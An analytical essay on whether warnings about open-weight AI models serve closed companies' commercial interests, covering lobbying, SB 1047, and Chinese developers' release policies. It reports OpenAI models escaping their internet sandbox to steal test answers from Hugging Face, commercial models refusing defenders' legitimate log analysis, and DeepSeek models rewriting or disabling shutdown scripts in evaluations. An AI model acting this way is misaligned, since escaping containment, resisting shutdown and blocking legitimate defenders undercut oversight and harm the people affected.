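In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers, but companies that already have lawyers and lobbyists can get a licence most easily.

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source (Business Insider, 2023). He also called this fear a weapon for lobbyists who want laws that would damage open source (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

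On 31 October, the day before Britain's AI summit, Mozilla published a joint statement that Ng, LeCun and eventually more than 1,800 others signed. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

LeCun's version of the charge was more accurate than Ng's, because the heads of Microsoft and Meta, which are much larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, mostly played down the risk of extinction. The critics also had commercial interests. LeCun worked at Meta, which was publishing its Llama models, and Ng invested in AI start-ups. Ng later joined Amazon's board, as disclosed in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from his education company.

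### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how moral campaigners and profit-seekers can end up backing the same rule. His example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because they profited from having no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups could back the same laws without ever meeting.

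Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" argument to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and executives who hoped regulation would shut out competitors as the bootleggers.

Yandle's theory explains why some rules win support, but not whether they are good. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it hoped to sell substitutes. The limits were still right, and the ozone layer is recovering. By contrast, in the late 1970s American regulators required new coal plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned fairly clean coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted to protect the market for their dirtier coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty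 Air* (1981) that the rule cost far more than necessary and might even make the air worse in places.

The profit-seekers gained in both cases, but they distorted the rule only in the second. Someone looking for capture in AI should therefore check whether a proposed rule burdens competitors more than the danger justifies.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, AI laboratory employees urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a safety bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that failed to meet these requirements.

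The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen's firm, the start-up investor Y Combinator, several trade groups and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

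OpenAI and Google lobbied against the bill, as Meta did. If closed companies were using safety to hurt open competitors, OpenAI and Google should have supported it. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, which might have suited it better, but it was not trying to get this bill passed. Anthropic fits the charge better, although the bill would have applied to its own models too.

Open-weight developers did have a specific grievance. Early drafts of the bill seemed to require developers to shut down copies of their models that they no longer controlled. Legislators fixed this, but developers would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent anyone from modifying their models to cause a disaster. The same standard applied to everyone, but a company that keeps its weights on its own servers could meet it much more easily.

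### "Full AI communism"

The dispute became much angrier in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3. Dean Ball, OpenAI's new head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). He meant that if nobody paid for AI, the state would end up providing it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, took the post as a confession of regulatory capture. Ball replied that he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese models, and OpenAI said he had not been speaking for the company.

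Ball's argument was mostly about money. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he thinks open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones but slow the development of better models, because investors won't spend billions on a lead that a free competitor soon erases. This confirms that someone senior at a closed company sees open weights as a commercial threat, but the argument didn't rely on safety concerns and doesn't show that anyone invented them. Someone who wants AI development to slow down could even take it as a reason to support open weights.

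On 24 July, a group of technology companies published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories concede that such models carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. Twenty-five companies signed at first, and OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. By early August, 235 had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). One of them was Venice, the company that had commissioned an uncensored model.

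Anthropic did not sign. Sacks warned that the company "won't stop until they kneecap open source", and the investor Bill Gurley attributed its absence to its business strategy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. On 27 July, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, because doing so would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

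Amodei disagreed with the signatories mainly about who benefits when everyone has a powerful model. He thought attackers might benefit more than defenders, especially in biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but developing a defence would take years.

The Next Web points out that Anthropic had recently made an argument its critics also use. On 12 June the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it had to switch both off worldwide. Anthropic objected that the order would achieve little because similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere. Supporters of open weights say the same about restricting Chinese models. Anthropic could consistently answer that continuing to sell a model it can monitor and withdraw is different from publishing one, though this position is also profitable for the company.

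### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics of restraint found their best example in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in software meant to limit their internet access, used it to reach the internet, and stole answers to the test from Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

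Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that when staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, leading commercial models blocked their requests because these contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. Forlini reports that Hugging Face later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

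OpenAI's disclosure confirms the attack and says Hugging Face was already investigating it with open models when the two companies made contact. It does not mention the refusals, so the account of those comes from Hugging Face.

The programmer Simon Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), he suggests that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. Hugging Face was more cautious, advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack but saying that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

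The incident shows that crude safeguards can hinder defenders when they most need help. But a closed model that recognized Hugging Face as a legitimate user would have solved most of the problem, and OpenAI later gave the company such access. The critics' better point is that Hugging Face, which hosts more models than anyone, did not have usable access when it needed it. Companies that decide which defenders to trust will sometimes exclude people who later need their help.

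The break-in is also awkward for the closed companies because the attack came from one of them. OpenAI had kept the prototype's weights secret, but this did not keep the model contained. Publishing the weights would not necessarily have been safer, because anyone could then have run the model with its safeguards off, and OpenAI could not have shut it down as it did in July.

### Lobbying and who gained from it

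Federal lobbying records offer some evidence about which companies are trying hardest to influence the rules. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives these figures for April to June 2026.

| Company | Spent on federal lobbying | Signed the July letter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | Yes |
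| Microsoft | About $3 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | No |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Yes |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Yes |

Anthropic's lobbying spending supports the charge to some extent. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), it was a record for the company and far more than would be expected from its size relative to Alphabet or Microsoft, and some of it went to lobbying on AI safety standards. But the five signatories together spent more than eight times as much. These totals don't show how much any company spent on open weights in particular, because they include lobbying on other issues, such as Meta's on child safety.

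Supporters of open weights have commercial motives too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run their own models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, finds self-interest on every side, including among academics like himself, whose research depends on open models. He is a professor at Cornell and also works for Google DeepMind.

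So far, federal policy has not favoured the closed companies. In August the White House showed companies a voluntary plan for the government to review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The plan covers only closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Three people who knew the policy confirmed the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic had captured the process, they would hardly have chosen a plan that delays their own products and exempts their cheapest competitors. By contrast, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Andreessen all had seats on the White House's AI council, according to Issue One.

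This could change. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the reviews to open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In early December, a software trade group was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

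The way the White House ran the review gives critics a better argument than its contents do. The government did not publish the plan, and companies not invited to the meeting did not know what was in it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes a nonprofit that normally favours regulation objecting that such a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Project Glasswing is open to a similar complaint, because it gave Anthropic's chosen partners a security advantage over their smaller competitors.

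OpenAI's open-weight releases are weaker evidence against the charge than they seem. In early 2025, according to Willison, Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and that August it released two. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* presents them partly as a way to get other countries to build on American AI. An email disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests a further motive. In October 2022 Altman told his board that publishing a model about as good as GPT-3 would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to Willison (2026). A large company can therefore hurt smaller competitors by releasing free models, just as it could by warning about such models.

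Some people who worry about open weights have little to gain. Bostrom and his colleagues described the unilateralist's curse in 2016, before any company sold access to a large language model. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Bengio is an academic. Critics can still point out that the Center for AI Safety has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. But the worry about irreversible releases predates the sale of access to these models, so the interest in protecting those sales cannot be its only source.

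### A convenient warning can still be true

Whether a norm benefits established companies is a separate question from whether it is mistaken. A stigma on dangerous open-weight releases would probably benefit Anthropic, but whether a particular model would help somebody make a pathogen depends on the model.

Motive does matter when people have to take a company's word for something. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new open-weight model is dangerous, and then hears a warning about it. By Bayes' rule,

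new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if dangerous ÷ chance of the warning if safe)

The old odds are 30 to 70. The chances in this table are invented for illustration.

| Who gives the warning | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Legislator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling a closed competitor | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Academic with no stake | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| The model's own developer, who delays the release | 40% | 2% | 90% |

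A closed company's self-interested warning is very weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because the company would probably have given the same warning about a safe one. But it should still raise a legislator's estimate of the danger slightly, so people who dismiss a risk because Anthropic mentioned it are making a mistake. If the company publishes a test that anyone can repeat, its motive hardly matters, because the legislator can rely on the result instead.

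### How people discount interested sources

Experiments show that audiences roughly follow this arithmetic. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read arguments about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) similarly found that a speech about industrial pollution changed more minds when it took a position that listeners would not have expected from the speaker's background or audience.

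People can also discount self-interested claims too much. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the trials' quality and who had paid for them. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid as when the government had. The doctors penalized rigorous industry trials as much as sloppy ones, although a rigorous method is supposed to protect against the sponsor's bias. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) found that people generally overestimate how much self-interest shapes others' attitudes, so audiences may suspect a motive where there is none.

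A developer who publishes open weights can therefore tell followers that a closed company is just attacking a competitor, and many will believe it without looking at the evidence. As with militants, the criticism would be much harder to dismiss if it came from insiders, such as EleutherAI or Meta. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 may have persuaded other open-weight developers more than anything Anthropic could have written.

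Nobody seems to have measured how much a company's business model weakens its moral authority among the people who publish models. A researcher could show them the same warning about a planned release, attribute it at random to a closed company, an open-weight company or a university, and ask whether they would still publish. Attaching a repeatable test to some of the warnings would show whether that restores the company's authority.

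### Rules that are harder to call self-serving

The simplest answer to the charge is to judge open and closed models by the same threshold, as Amodei proposed. For example, a rule against releasing models that give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen would apply to Claude as much as to Kimi, but not to the small models that start-ups and universities produce.

An equal threshold will still be harder for open-weight developers to meet. A closed model can pass because its safeguards block dangerous requests, but an open-weight model has to pass with its safeguards removed, since any user can remove them. This heavier burden comes from what users can do, though open-weight developers will call it bias. To be fair, testers should also attack the closed model as hard as a determined user would, and count the risk that somebody steals its weights or that it escapes from its developer,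 as OpenAI's models did. A closed company that fails should face the same condemnation as an open one.

The testers also need to be independent of both sides. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are better placed to run the tests than any laboratory, though a government that wants its own AI industry to win also has a stake in the results. A panel could include open-weight developers and publish its methods, its members' investments and its reasons for each decision. Large companies could fund the tests through a compulsory fee, so that small developers would not have to choose between paying for an expensive test and risking a bad reputation.

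Closed companies could make their warnings more credible by accepting costs. If Anthropic thinks a competitor's model is too dangerous to publish, it could offer free access to its own model to the defenders who were counting on the competitor's. It could publish the criteria for access and have someone outside the company hear appeals. Anthropic would then lose money on the restraint it recommends, and a defender like Hugging Face would know before an attack whether it could get help.

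## Chinese open-weight developers

Much of the debate over open weights has taken place in the United States, but Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, used benchmark scores to put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Without the Chinese releases, people would have had to wait roughly three months longer for open weights that good. The lag in hacking skills is larger, as Epoch AI found with GLM-5.3.

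These companies also release the models that other people turn into uncensored versions, which tend to appear soon after a major open-weight release. A pseudonymous uploader may not care what researchers think, but can only modify a model after someone has published it. The companies have offices, investors and well-known scientists, so they have reputations to lose, but it is less clear whose disapproval they would mind.

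### Promises in Seoul and Beijing

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to define in advance which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only one from mainland China. The frameworks were due by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, later listed twelve published policies, none of them from a Chinese company.

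That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models could do, and to make a team responsible for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared these promises with Western ones soon afterwards, when Chinese reasoning models were already competing with OpenAI's o1. The two sets overlap a good deal, but the Chinese companies did not promise to hold back a model that failed its tests.

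Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more detailed framework in July 2025. Its red lines mark dangers that developers should never accept, and its yellow lines give early warning. The laboratory applied it to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered seven areas, including hacking, biology and self-replication. No model had crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it gives Chinese developers a standard written by Chinese scientists.

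Some of its concerns also come from exchanges between scientists. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other researchers from China and the West met in Beijing and signed a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A joint list is harder to dismiss as foreign pressure than an American letter about China would be.

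Foreign users could also influence Chinese developers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models worldwide. But a company that downloads the weights usually pays the developer nothing and may value the model because the developer can't control it. Customers of the hosted service have more influence because they can switch to another provider, though low prices probably matter more to most of them than careful release.

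### Openness and control in Beijing

On 17 July 2026, at an AI conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for more support for open-source AI and described the moment as a "rare, historic opportunity". In the speech, he also warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) notes that observers have speculated about a crackdown on open-weight models since DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared in January 2025, but developers have kept releasing them.

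Beijing can want both openness and control because open models win foreign users and put pressure on American companies' prices, while officials keep the power to stop any release that worries them. This balance may not last. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership's priorities shift with its view of China's technology and economy. Meinhardt and Nong likewise see no guarantee that state support for open weights will continue.

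Hogue-Spears argued in August, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, that Beijing could control a model as capable as Mythos by adding little to its existing rules. Those rules have gaps. In 2025, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which could both use the exemptions for open-source AI, pointed out that these exemptions could create risks if nobody monitored them properly, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025).

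If Beijing forbade a release, that would be deterrence by punishment. Chinese developers can be identified, though Washington can do little to punish them. Reputation matters more before officials have decided what to forbid, and two companies behaved quite differently during that period.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the day before Xi's speech. Within a day, the model had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on a frontend coding leaderboard. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights later that month and uploaded them on 27 July, a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

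Moonshot uploaded the model eleven days after announcing it. Z.ai planned a similar gap for GLM-5.3 the following month, but gave safety as the reason. Moonshot's early upload suggests that the company expected more credit for being fast than for taking extra time. It doesn't show that the company was careless, because Moonshot may have finished its safety tests before the announcement. Promising a date makes it harder to act on a bad test result, because users will notice a delay and ask what went wrong.

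Some of the most prominent criticism concerned money and geopolitics. Dean Ball warned about "full AI communism" and wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable open-weight model. His surprise was more a comment on the Chinese government than on Moonshot's testing, and it gave the company's engineers nothing specific to fix. Any embarrassment it caused had little visible effect on Moonshot, which by December had the best downloadable model in Raschka's comparison.

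It would be more useful for outsiders to ask whether a developer published its safety results before releasing the weights, when it could still withhold them, and which result would have made it withhold the weights. Moonshot could answer such questions without accepting that open weights are bad.

### What Concordia found in DeepSeek's model

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that DeepSeek's V3.2 model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that this was no reason to skip safety testing. DeepSeek paid Concordia to independently evaluate a later model, V4 Pro 0813.

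Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that Concordia and DeepSeek agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ran tests with and without guardrails, the filters a company puts around a model on its own servers.

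V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help users with laboratory problems. It was substantially safer than its predecessor.

The model's safeguards were much less reassuring. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia used attacks that adapted to its defences. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. DeepSeek's guardrails do not come with the downloaded weights, so the results without guardrails are more relevant to an open-weight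 release. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) raised this as a concern for companies that run the model themselves.

The shutdown figures call for some caution because Concordia often saw signs that the model recognized the test, which may have changed its behaviour. A month earlier, the Beijing group Fangcun AI had tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. It disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model may mostly have been trying to finish its task, but that would still be a problem for an operator who forgot to tell it to allow shutdown.

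Paying for an evaluation without being able to suppress the results is a fairly good signal of care. But *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released the model on 13 August and Concordia published its report on 25 November. By then the weights had been public for 104 days and could not be recalled, whatever the evaluation found.

Concordia also tested the model through an online interface, so it could not alter the weights. Its tests without guardrails left the model's trained refusals in place, but people who make uncensored models remove those too. The worst case is therefore probably worse than those tests showed.

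### Two approvals for one model

On 3 December DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". The company says it will keep publishing open weights, but it now requires separate approvals for hosting a model on its own servers and for releasing the weights. DeepSeek could therefore approve a model for hosting but not release its weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

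DeepSeek assesses each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, its testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the model's release channel reduce the risk enough. If a model is intended for open release, they test it without server guardrails. Zhao (赵, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"* that loss of control covers a model that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down, including one that copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

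The results put the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. Its overall ranking doesn't affect its tier, because a mediocre model could still be unusually good at biology. Cheng (程, 2026) sets out the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | Comparison within one area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the ordinary assessment |
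| L2 | Matches or beats that model, but is below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Matches or beats the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to assess how close the remaining risk comes to a level it would not accept. If the risk is too high, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the capability is the most useful of these options for open weights, provided users can't easily train it back in.

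The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. Epoch AI's index of hacking skills shows how this could work, although DeepSeek may use different tests. In October the best open-weight model scored 160 and the best closed model scored 171. A new DeepSeek model with a score of 165 would be in L2. If Moonshot then published an open-weight model that scored 168, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment.

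This rule has a sensible basis, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download a better one, as Gokaslan and Cohen argued about GPT-2. But if every developer adopted the same rule, the least cautious would set the limit for all the others. Danger could also accumulate across releases even if no single release added much. DeepSeek requires its assessors to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which could help if the committee gives the cumulative contribution real weight.

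The policy would not have held back V4 Pro 0813. Concordia found the model weaker than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so it would presumably have been in L1 in all of them. DeepSeek therefore gives up little by keeping its promise for now, like a biologist who promises not to build a mirror bacterium that nobody can build yet. It will give up more when it has a model in L3 and competitors are about to publish theirs.

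Outsiders will also struggle to check the most important decisions. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin. Western companies have much the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. DeepSeek has promised to state its reasons for each release in the model's documentation, so critics will at least be able to dispute those reasons.

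DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester, but most committee members still work for the company that benefits from the release.

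### What moved DeepSeek

The policy's wording suggests that DeepSeek was writing with regulators in mind. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code for those models lists nearly the same four dangers and calls for companies to use outside evaluators and publish summaries of their safety frameworks. The European AI Office had selected Concordia for a workshop on the qualifications of such evaluators. The EU exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

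DeepSeek's policy also shows Chinese influences. China's 2023 rules on ethics review require a science and technology ethics committee to have at least seven members, the same minimum that DeepSeek chose. The policy refers to red-line categories in the second version of the framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A company that expected tighter rules from the Chinese government could use such a policy to show that it was already managing the danger, and perhaps to protect its right to publish weights.

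Developers' own concerns may also have mattered. Liu groups the policy with OpenAI's decision to pause some internal training and Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run from November to January, both made for safety reasons. DeepSeek's staff may have wanted to be as careful as their competitors, or at least to appear so. Liu adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

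Expected regulation seems the best explanation for the policy's form, but it doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek let Concordia publish such unflattering figures. Pressure from customers is a weaker explanation. Fangcun reports that in the week after its release, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Users were evidently not waiting for a risk policy, although some large companies may have asked for one privately.

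Other companies' behaviour could help distinguish between these explanations. If Beijing asked for the policy, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai should publish similar ones within months, probably with similar committees. If European law was the main reason, companies that sell in Europe should follow, and those that don't should have little reason to. Sales records could show whether customers had asked for safety documents before December, and whether they bought more afterwards.

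A professional norm would be easiest to recognize when following it put a developer at a disadvantage. If DeepSeek kept an L3 model on its own servers while a competitor published an equivalent one, and no official had objected to releasing either model, that would be good evidence that DeepSeek's researchers cared about the danger or about one another's opinion. Drafts of the policy and minutes of committee meetings would be even better evidence, but DeepSeek has little reason to publish them.

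### Western appeals and Chinese concerns

Some people think that Western appeals have little influence in China because they come alongside export controls and rivalry. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the bill that advanced in Congress in September would favour American open models over Chinese ones. A Chinese engineer who hears an American official call a release reckless can reasonably suspect that the official would also object to a careful Chinese model if it sold well.

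This weakens deterrence even if the warning is correct, because a Chinese company that stopped publishing weights would still face the chip controls. It would also lose foreign users, some of whom would switch to American models, so it would give its competitors what they wanted and get little in return.

But Chinese researchers have similar concerns of their own. DeepSeek rarely comments publicly, but in November 2025 its researcher Chen Deli warned about AI's "dangerous" effects on society, including on jobs (Thorbecke, 2025, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*). Fangcun's core members come from Tsinghua University, and Reuters called its report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were working on red lines long before DeepSeek adopted a release policy.

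There is good evidence that these concerns are sincere, but less evidence that the people who hold them can stop a release. Chen's warning did not commit DeepSeek to withholding anything. Chinese critics must also work within limits set by a government that currently wants open models to spread. Still, they can call a release dangerous without seeming to want Chinese AI to fail. Western scientists who share their concerns would probably achieve more by improving Chinese tests or signing joint statements than by publicly scolding Chinese companies.

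### Naver and G42

South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42 both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and published frameworks. Naver published its framework within weeks of the summit, which the South Korean government had co-hosted. It committed to assessing its most capable models for misuse and loss of control every three months, or sooner if their capabilities grew sixfold. Outsiders can easily check whether Naver keeps to this schedule if it publishes the dates and results.

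G42's framework, published in February 2025, set thresholds for biological threats and offensive hacking and linked them to stronger safeguards and tighter security for the model's weights. Because these thresholds are tied to particular dangers, they don't become looser just because a competitor releases a stronger model, unlike DeepSeek's tiers.

G42 also had a commercial reason to reassure Americans. It needs advanced American chips, which require export licences, and in 2024 it accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft that came with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Export controls encouraged G42 to seek American approval because it could expect to get the chips in return, whereas they give Chinese developers a reason to distrust American warnings.
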